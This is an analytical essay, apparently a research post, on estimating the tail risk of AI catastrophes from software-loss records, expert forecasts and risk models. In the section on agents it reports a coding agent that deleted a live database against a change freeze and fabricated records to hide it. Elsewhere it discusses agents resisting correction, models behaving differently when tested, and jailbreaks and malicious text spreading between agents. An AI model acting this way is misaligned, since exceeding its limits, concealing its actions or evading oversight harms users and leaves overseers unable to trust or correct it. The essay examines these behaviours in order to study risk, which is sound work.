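|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, rapid progress (α = 0.18) | 43% | 15% | 5% |
| Panel, slow progress (α = 0.27) | 35% | 6% | 1% |
| Software, accidents (α = 0.64) | 13% | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| Software, attacks (α = 0.90) | 6% | 0.01% | 0.00003% |

Even under slow progress, the experts' probability of losing 10% of humanity is about 400 times what the heavier of the two software tails implies. The comparison is rough because the software tails measure money. It also requires extrapolating from 50 deaths to 820 million, a factor of 16 million, whereas Henderson and colleagues extrapolated their insurance data to events up to 1,000 times as large as the biggest they had observed.

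The slope is also rough, partly because some of the experts may have been thinking of events that cost $100 billion but kill nobody. Removing such events would lower the chance of at least 50 deaths and make the tail even flatter. If only half of the expected events killed at least 50 people, α would be 0.14 under rapid progress and 0.23 under slow progress.

Another option is to treat the $100 billion as the real threshold. One Manifold question counted each death as $10 million of damage, which would make $100 billion equivalent to 10,000 deaths. Starting from 10,000 deaths gives an α of 0.26 to 0.40. The upper value is close to the lowest estimates for stolen records, but still below those for financial losses from software failures.

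The questions about 50 deaths and 820 million deaths are also hard to compare because only the second assumes a particular speed of AI progress. Under rapid progress, experts would probably give 50 deaths a probability above 62%. If they gave it 90%, α would be 0.23 instead of 0.18. Under slow progress, they might give it only 40%, which would lower α from 0.27 to 0.24. Most of the difference between the two slopes could therefore disappear if both questions assumed the same speed of progress.

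Finally, the median answers to separate questions may come from different people, so the curve that connects them may not match any one expert's beliefs. It would be better to calculate a slope for each expert and then take the median. The institute did something similar when it calculated AI's share of total catastrophic risk for each respondent. None of these corrections would bring α close to 0.9, because the probabilities of 5% and 1% are too high for that.

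### Error or judgement

The flat tail could be a mistake. People struggle to distinguish very small probabilities, and a forecaster who thinks something is "unlikely" may write 1% whether the true chance is one in a hundred or one in a million. In research connected with the 2022 tournament, the public's median estimate of extinction risk was 5% with one wording of the question and 1 in 15 million with another. Experts and superforecasters are presumably more careful, but nobody has tested their accuracy on events this rare or this far ahead.

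The forecasters' answers depended heavily on how capable AI becomes, which is harder to explain if they just chose a small number. Their median risk was more than 12 times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2030, and 5 times as high for 2050. They also gave reasons that bear directly on how far a disaster can spread, such as the time society needs to respond. Their answers look more like a judgement that powerful AI can fail in ways that earlier software could not.

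The 1% under slow progress is harder to explain this way, because the scenario describes AI as an assistant. But the scenario covers only the period up to 2030, and AI could become much more powerful in the following 20 years. The estimate for 2030, before that can happen, is only 0.08%.

The panel's answers are also compatible with Dickens's view. The sizes of most AI disasters could follow a tail as steep as that of ordinary software failures, while a few disasters with a different cause kill a large part of humanity. Those few would make up about 1 in 96 disasters with at least 50 deaths under slow progress, and 1 in 19 under rapid progress. Connecting the two answers with a straight line leaves out this possibility, because it spreads the risk evenly over every size in between.

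Also asking forecasters for the probability of an AI event that kills at least a million people by 2050 could help distinguish the two. A forecaster who believes in the straight line should answer 6% under slow progress and 15% under rapid progress. A forecaster who expects mostly small accidents and a separate risk of near-total disaster should answer only slightly more than 1% and 5%. If a forecaster gave 1% for both a million and 820 million deaths and could not explain why, carelessness about small probabilities would be the more likely reason.

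## Whether AI belongs with past software failures

The experts on the 2026 panel gave AI catastrophes a far flatter tail than past software losses have. That is reasonable only if AI can fail in ways that earlier software could not, so the disagreement is about which reference class to use. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach discussed the problem of choosing one in 1949. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that people construct probabilities from models, so the choice of class is not a problem in principle. A forecaster still has to pick a class and defend it.

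A reference class can be useful without matching AI in every respect. A difference matters to a forecast only if it changes how often failures happen (frequency), how badly each one harms a victim (severity), how many victims share one cause (correlation), or how quickly people can stop and repair the harm (recovery).

### AI as ordinary software

AI systems are programs that run on the same computers as other software. According to Trout and colleagues, Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 60% of the cloud services that AI agents run on. When one of these companies' cloud regions fails, the agents there stop along with the other software, and insurers have modelled such outages for years. Agents also work through ordinary business software. Researchers found a flaw in Salesforce's agent product that could have leaked customer data from every agent built with it, much as a flaw in any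 shared component could.

Like other software companies, AI companies decide how thoroughly to test an update, how fast to release it and when to withdraw it. Poor decisions of this kind turned a small bug into the CrowdStrike outage. AI companies can also reverse their mistakes. In 2025, OpenAI changed its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, found that it flattered users and reinforced some people's delusions, and undid the change a week later.

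The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend this view at length in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They discuss accidents, misuse and misalignment, and recommend resilience as the main protection against catastrophe. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without giving it the right goals. Slow spread would give society more time to respond to failures, and effective control would make recovery about as easy as it has been for other software.

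Narayanan and Kapoor present their account as the median outcome, without giving probabilities. Someone could accept it as the most likely future and still think there is a 5% chance that AI turns out very differently, and most of the risk of catastrophe could come from that 5%.

### What is different about agents

An AI agent receives instructions in ordinary language, makes a plan and acts on it with little or no human oversight. Trout and colleagues contrast this with most business software, which has a narrow purpose and gives the same output for the same input. An agent accepts almost any request, so its developers cannot list everything it might do wrong. A coding agent made by the company Replit was told to freeze all changes, but it deleted a live database and invented about 4,000 records to hide the deletion.

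Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Risk analysis in nuclear power and aviation assumes that engineers can identify the main ways a system fails, and this assumption suits AI poorly. New kinds of failure make failures more frequent, and errors by AI agents that go unnoticed delay recovery, as the false shortfalls in the Post Office's Horizon system did for years.

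The most important claimed difference between AI and past software is that an AI agent pursues goals and might resist or evade correction. Human attackers also pursue goals, hide and adapt to defences, so in this respect a resisting agent is more like a malicious failure than a negligent one. The loss databases do not consistently show a heavier tail for malicious failures, which is some reason to doubt that goals alone make the worst cases more common. This evidence may not carry over to AI, because human attackers cannot copy themselves, and they often want money and fear arrest.

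Resistance would mainly affect recovery, and slower recovery can make the tail heavier. Suppose that the damage from a failure doubles every day until someone stops it, and that people stop half of the ongoing failures each day. The chance that a failure lasts n days is then 2^(−n), and by then its damage has grown by a factor of 2^n, so losses follow a power law with α = 1. If resistance lowered the share stopped each day from 50% to 29%, α would fall to 0.5. The chance that a loss grows a further tenfold would rise from 10% to 32%, and a further thousandfold from 0.1% to 3%.

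This calculation applies only to failures that spread or escalate. An agent that deletes one database does its damage at once, however persistent it is. Trout and colleagues also report that strange behaviour among groups of interacting agents has not yet lasted long or caused catastrophic losses. In an early example from 2023, users prompted Microsoft's Bing chatbot to play an "evil" character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts in its searches, which made the character easier to bring out again. This unplanned feedback loop did little damage.

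The table gives the likely effect of each difference.

| Difference | Frequency | Severity for each victim | Correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended tasks | More kinds of failure | Higher where agents control money or machinery | Little change | Slower if errors look plausible |
| Pursuit of goals | More harm that resembles an attack | Higher if agents get around safeguards | Higher if copies behave alike | Much slower if agents resist |
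| Few model providers | Little change | Little change | Much higher | Depends on backups |
| Rapid change | Could rise or fall | Rises as agents do more important work | Higher when everyone updates together | Faster repairs, but less time to prepare |

### Dependence on a few providers

Most AI applications send their requests to a large model that another company runs. Trout and colleagues report that three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for more than 80% of deployments. A flaw in one provider's model could therefore affect thousands of organisations at once. A company's employees can also fall for the same trick, but unlike employees, all copies of a model can be replaced with an identical new version on the same day.

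As a simplified example, suppose that 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. If the failures are independent, about 100 companies suffer one in a typical year, and the total loss is close to $100 million. Now suppose instead that the companies are split evenly among three providers, and that each provider has a 1% chance a year of a failure that costs every one of its customers $1 million. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but most years have no losses and about 3% of years have losses of $3.3 billion. Data on individual companies would look the same in both cases.

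A failure of this kind is less likely to reach every customer because each provider runs several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most developers keep a backup with another provider. But if thousands of customers switched to their backups at once, they could overload the remaining providers, as reconnecting servers overloaded Amazon's systems in October 2025.

Backups also do not help against a weakness that all the models share. Researchers have demonstrated instructions that bypass the safeguards of many models, and malicious text that spreads from agent to agent. Trout and colleagues know of no major loss from such an attack, and note that developers replace much of the technology every few months, so hidden flaws have less time to accumulate. They think the risk of correlated losses is low today, or manageable because insurers exclude it from their policies, but they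 expect it to grow quickly.

A new model can also change everyone's risk even if it has no flaws itself. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The company restricted access at first so that defenders could fix their software. An attacker with a similar model could threaten organisations that use no AI at all, and a count of AI customers would leave those organisations out.

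Many organisations already depend on the same software, as Log4Shell and CrowdStrike showed, so the record of system-wide events is a reasonable starting point for estimating the cost of an AI provider's outage. It is a weaker guide to the harm that would result if the provider's model kept running and gave thousands of organisations the same harmful advice.

### Faster change than the data can follow

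Insurers normally start with small policies, collect losses and expand as their estimates improve. Trout and colleagues think this will not work for AI agents. The length of the tasks that agents can complete without human help is doubling about every four months, which is an eightfold increase over a one-year policy. Incidents took an average of 1,018 days to appear in the Advisen database. At the same rate of growth, task length would increase about 300-fold in that time. The systems that caused the recorded losses would therefore be long out of date, although longer tasks do not cause proportionally larger losses.

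Jackson and colleagues make the related point that researchers need to know what cyberattacks look like without AI to measure how much it adds to the risk. As attackers adopt AI in ways that outsiders can't see, researchers will lose that comparison. Records from before 2023 will become more useful as a baseline, though less representative of current attacks.

Rapid change also speeds up learning. Trout and colleagues estimate that developing a product, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months for AI agents, compared with ten years for cars and 50 for nuclear power plants. Even with few accidents to learn from, nuclear insurers were rating incidents accurately by the 1970s, probably because they relied on engineers and on-site inspections. Trout and colleagues want insurers to treat frequent tests of AI systems as a partial substitute for past claims. But a nuclear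 plant changes little between inspections, so AI tests would have to be much more frequent to be as useful.

### Can any reference class support a probability?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they reject reference classes for AI by placing cases on a spectrum. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to future ones, and using a different dataset on car accidents might change a driver's estimated risk by 20%. The right class for a country leaving the euro is much less clear, and the right class for extinction by AI is even less clear. In their view, we can't learn from animal extinctions or earlier accidents whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

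They accept extrapolation to extinction in one case, the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can infer how often large ones occur. Physics and nuclear test data then indicate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Extrapolating the severity of software failures has the same form, but nobody has a comparable theory connecting small failures to large ones.

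Narayanan and Kapoor argue that without past cases or a theory to base it on, a probability of AI catastrophe is only a guess, and that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of guesses that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to forecasting as research, but they want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. A reader replied that the same uncertainty applies to their own prediction that restricting AI would probably increase the risk, and that a good policy should also work if the risk is high.

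Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody can check who is good at forecasting very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show that the other is better. The number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about fairly likely events. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if all the questions also had true probabilities below 1%. A large tournament could therefore identify someone who consistently overestimates small risks, but it could not show that skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to AI.

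The post *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that everyone makes forecasts, and that calling a risk "negligible" only makes the forecast vaguer. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some commentators called an invasion unlikely and others called it a distinct possibility. Metaculus users raised their estimate from 34% in mid-December to 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. That is a good result for a question with no obvious reference class, but invasions have many precedents and the answer came within weeks.

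One of the post's examples also shows, unintentionally, how mistakes are easier to find when estimates are given as numbers. In the example, a person puts existential risk from AI at one in a million. The person sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These figures are inconsistent, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, already ten times the stated total. Nobody could have found this error if the person had said only that the risk was very low.

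Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, takes a position between the two. If a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen, the probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6, because all the unseen sides could have stars. Lohn calls the lower figure the Belief in a star and the higher one its Plausibility. An estimate based only on the three visible sides would be 1/3, which hides how much is unknown.

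A 25% probability of extinction by AI can rest on very different amounts of evidence. One expert may have strong evidence on both sides, with 25% of it pointing to extinction. Another may have almost none, with 0.1% for extinction, 0.3% against and 99.6% unknown. Lohn thinks AI risk is closer to the second case, while cyber intrusions are common enough for ordinary statistics. By that standard, forecasters can justify a rate for shared outages but should give a wide range for a loss of control.

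### Cars, factories and new species

A reader of Grilo's work on war and extinction objected that this kind of extrapolation can draw an invalid conclusion from correct data. By the same method, someone could count the people killed by cars and factory machines, find that they were a tiny share of humanity, and conclude that AI, as another kind of machine, is extremely unlikely to kill everyone.

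Grilo agreed that advanced AI does not belong in the same reference class as cars, because car accidents do not involve the features that could make AI dangerous. Grilo preferred the history of extinctions, in which species often died out after meeting a new species to which they had not adapted. Past wars, by contrast, are a good reference class for future wars because they share the same causes. The data on wars also come much closer to extinction in severity, since the deadliest year of war killed about 0.3% of humanity and extinction would be only about 300 times worse.

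Grilo's answer suggests judging whether past software failures are a good guide to an AI risk by whether the causes are the same and how far the forecast goes beyond the record. By those tests, past failures are a fairly good guide to a $1 trillion outage at an AI provider, which would have familiar causes and cost about 14 times as much as the most expensive event in Johansmeyer's latest catalogue. They are a poor guide to an AI disaster that killed 10% of humanity. Such a disaster would kill more than two million times as many people as the two 737 MAX crashes, and it would almost certainly need a cause that no earlier software failure had.

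### A threshold that changes the tail

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models a sudden change in AI's behaviour mathematically. The model has a control parameter c, which could stand for computing power, autonomy or the intensity of attacks. Below a critical value c₀, the system stays in a safe state and causes no loss. Above it, that state becomes unstable, and the system jumps to a harmful one. Because c varies at random, it sometimes crosses the threshold.

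The tail then depends on how the loss Y varies beyond the threshold. If the loss grows as the k-th power of the distance c − c₀, a huge loss requires a huge value of c. The loss has a power-law tail if c has one, and a maximum if c has a maximum. The alternative is a loss that is greatest just past the threshold and falls as c rises further:

Y ∝ (c − c₀)^(−k)

The loss then exceeds y only if c falls within a narrow band above c₀ whose width is proportional to y^(−1/k). If c is about equally likely to fall anywhere near c₀, the loss follows a power law with α = 1/k. With k = 2, for example, α is 0.5. Losses can therefore have a heavy tail even if c varies only a little.

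Perrier's proof starts with a loss that becomes infinite at the threshold, but then uses a formula in which the loss grows with distance from the threshold. The model also reduces an AI system to a single number, sets all losses below the threshold to zero, and produces a power law only with an infinite loss or an unlimited parameter. Perrier calls it a toy model and does not fit it to data. It shows that a threshold can produce a heavy tail under certain assumptions, but it is not evidence that AI has such a threshold.

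The model is still useful as a warning that, if every recorded failure happened below the threshold, even a perfect record of them would contain no information about losses above it. Measurements of c, which nobody yet knows, would be more helpful, and Perrier recommends keeping c well below c₀.

### Giving weight to both answers

A forecaster who is unsure whether AI belongs with past software can combine both possibilities:

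P(L > x) = (1 − ε) × S_old(x) + ε × S_new(x)

Here L is the largest AI-caused loss in a year, and ε is the probability the forecaster assigns to AI failures following a new pattern. S_old(x) is the probability that L exceeds x if AI failures follow the software record, and S_new(x) is the same probability if they follow a new pattern.

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) uses a similar formula for a warehouse that replaces ordinary machines with AI robots. Most delays follow the known distribution for the old machines, and a small share ε follow a heavy-tailed one. Experts choose an initial ε and adjust it as data arrive. Because ε is a share of individual cases, a busy warehouse will soon produce enough data to estimate it. A credence that AI failures as a whole follow a new pattern is much harder to correct, because that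 pattern may produce nothing unusual for years.

For example, let x be $1 trillion and S_old be 0.1% a year, close to the rate of such cyber events implied by α = 0.90. Suppose the forecaster has 5% credence in a new pattern with a 2% annual risk. The old pattern contributes 0.95 × 0.1%, or 0.095%, and the new one contributes 0.05 × 2%, or 0.1%. The total is about 0.2% a year, and about half of it comes from a pattern on which the software record has no data.

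The next table varies the credence and holds both annual risks fixed. The last column applies Bayes' rule after three years without a $1 trillion loss.

| Credence in a new pattern | Total annual risk | Share from the new pattern | Credence after three quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12% | 17% | 0.94% |
| 5% | 0.20% | 51% | 4.7% |
| 20% | 0.48% | 83% | 19% |

Quiet years barely change the credence that AI follows the new pattern, because they are likely under both patterns. The chance of three in a row is 99.7% under the old pattern and 94.1% under the new one. It would take about 37 quiet years to halve a credence of 5%, but a single $1 trillion loss caused by AI would raise that credence to 51%.

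Better software data would not lower the total much either. If researchers showed that the old rate was 0.05% a year, the total would fall only from 0.195% to about 0.15%. Even if the old rate were zero, the total would still be 0.1%. Researchers can use the software record to estimate a minimum risk, but not to show that the total is low.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a LessWrong-style Bayesian essay, goes further and argues that even a thousand years of safe AI would not settle whether AI follows the pattern of past software failures. That is wrong if the new pattern carries a constant 2% annual risk, because a thousand safe years would practically rule it out. But the claim holds if the danger begins only with a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. Safe years before then are equally likely under the old and new patterns, so a 5% credence in the new one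 would stay at 5%. The essay also points out that the same event can move people's estimates in opposite directions. If a new model finds many security flaws, one person may see evidence that capabilities are growing faster than control, while another may see a warning that will prompt governments to act.

Evidence that is much more likely under one pattern than the other would be more useful. If a test result is five times as likely under the new pattern, it raises a credence in that pattern from 5% to 21%. About 84 quiet years would cancel out that increase.

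### Evidence beyond historical rates

Data on past software failures are most useful for ordinary malfunctions and shared outages. Analysts can use operators' logs to measure how often services fail and how long repairs take, and can roughly estimate the total cost from the catalogue of system-wide events. Some of these figures will still apply even if AI failures follow a new pattern. A hospital that loses its computers for a day suffers much the same harm whether an engineer, a criminal or an AI agent caused the failure.

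Tests can show whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network. But *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) stresses that test scores are only an input to a risk estimate. A score does not show how many people would misuse the ability, how well their targets would defend themselves or how much damage would follow. Jackson and colleagues add that models may reach the maximum score on a test or behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

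Scenario models connect these pieces. Jackson and colleagues describe a method for cyberattacks that amounts to the following calculation:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

Past attacks provide a baseline for each factor, and experts use test results to estimate how much AI changes it. Because an attack has several steps, small improvements at each step can greatly increase the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If an attack needs five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 70%, it succeeds about 17% of the time, more than five times as often.

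That result depends on the steps being independent, which is doubtful because the same skill may help with all of them. If one skill decided every step, AI would raise the chance of success only from 50% to 70%. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models assume independence anyway. A model with ten uncertain quantities has 45 pairs that could be related, and little data exists on any of them.

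The approach comes from nuclear power, where a 1975 American study of reactor safety divided a major accident into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined them. Engineers knew what parts a reactor had and what each was for, but AI developers lack this knowledge of their models because they train them instead of designing them part by part. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that for the most advanced AI, analysts cannot list all the relevant events. It proposes writing detailed stories of possible disasters and then assigning each a loss and a probability. This can reveal dangers that the historical record leaves out, but the probabilities will still be judgements, and the estimate will omit any disaster that nobody imagines.

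Researchers have also tried to estimate the probability of a model's worst behaviour directly. The simplest way is to run the model many times and count the failures, but showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a billion requests takes about three billion requests without a failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes looking inside the model instead. For example, if a catastrophic action requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is independently active 1% of the time, the probability that all 20 are active is 0.01^20, or 10^(−40), which is too small to measure by testing.

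The assumption of independence could again be wrong. A model that deliberately waited for a chance to cause harm might activate all 20 features together, and the true probability could then be as high as 1%. The centre hopes to detect such connections, but in experiments its methods had not outperformed importance sampling, a standard method that concentrates tests on the inputs most likely to cause trouble. Any such estimate also holds only for a particular mix of requests, so if people use the model differently after release, researchers will need records of that use to correct the estimate.
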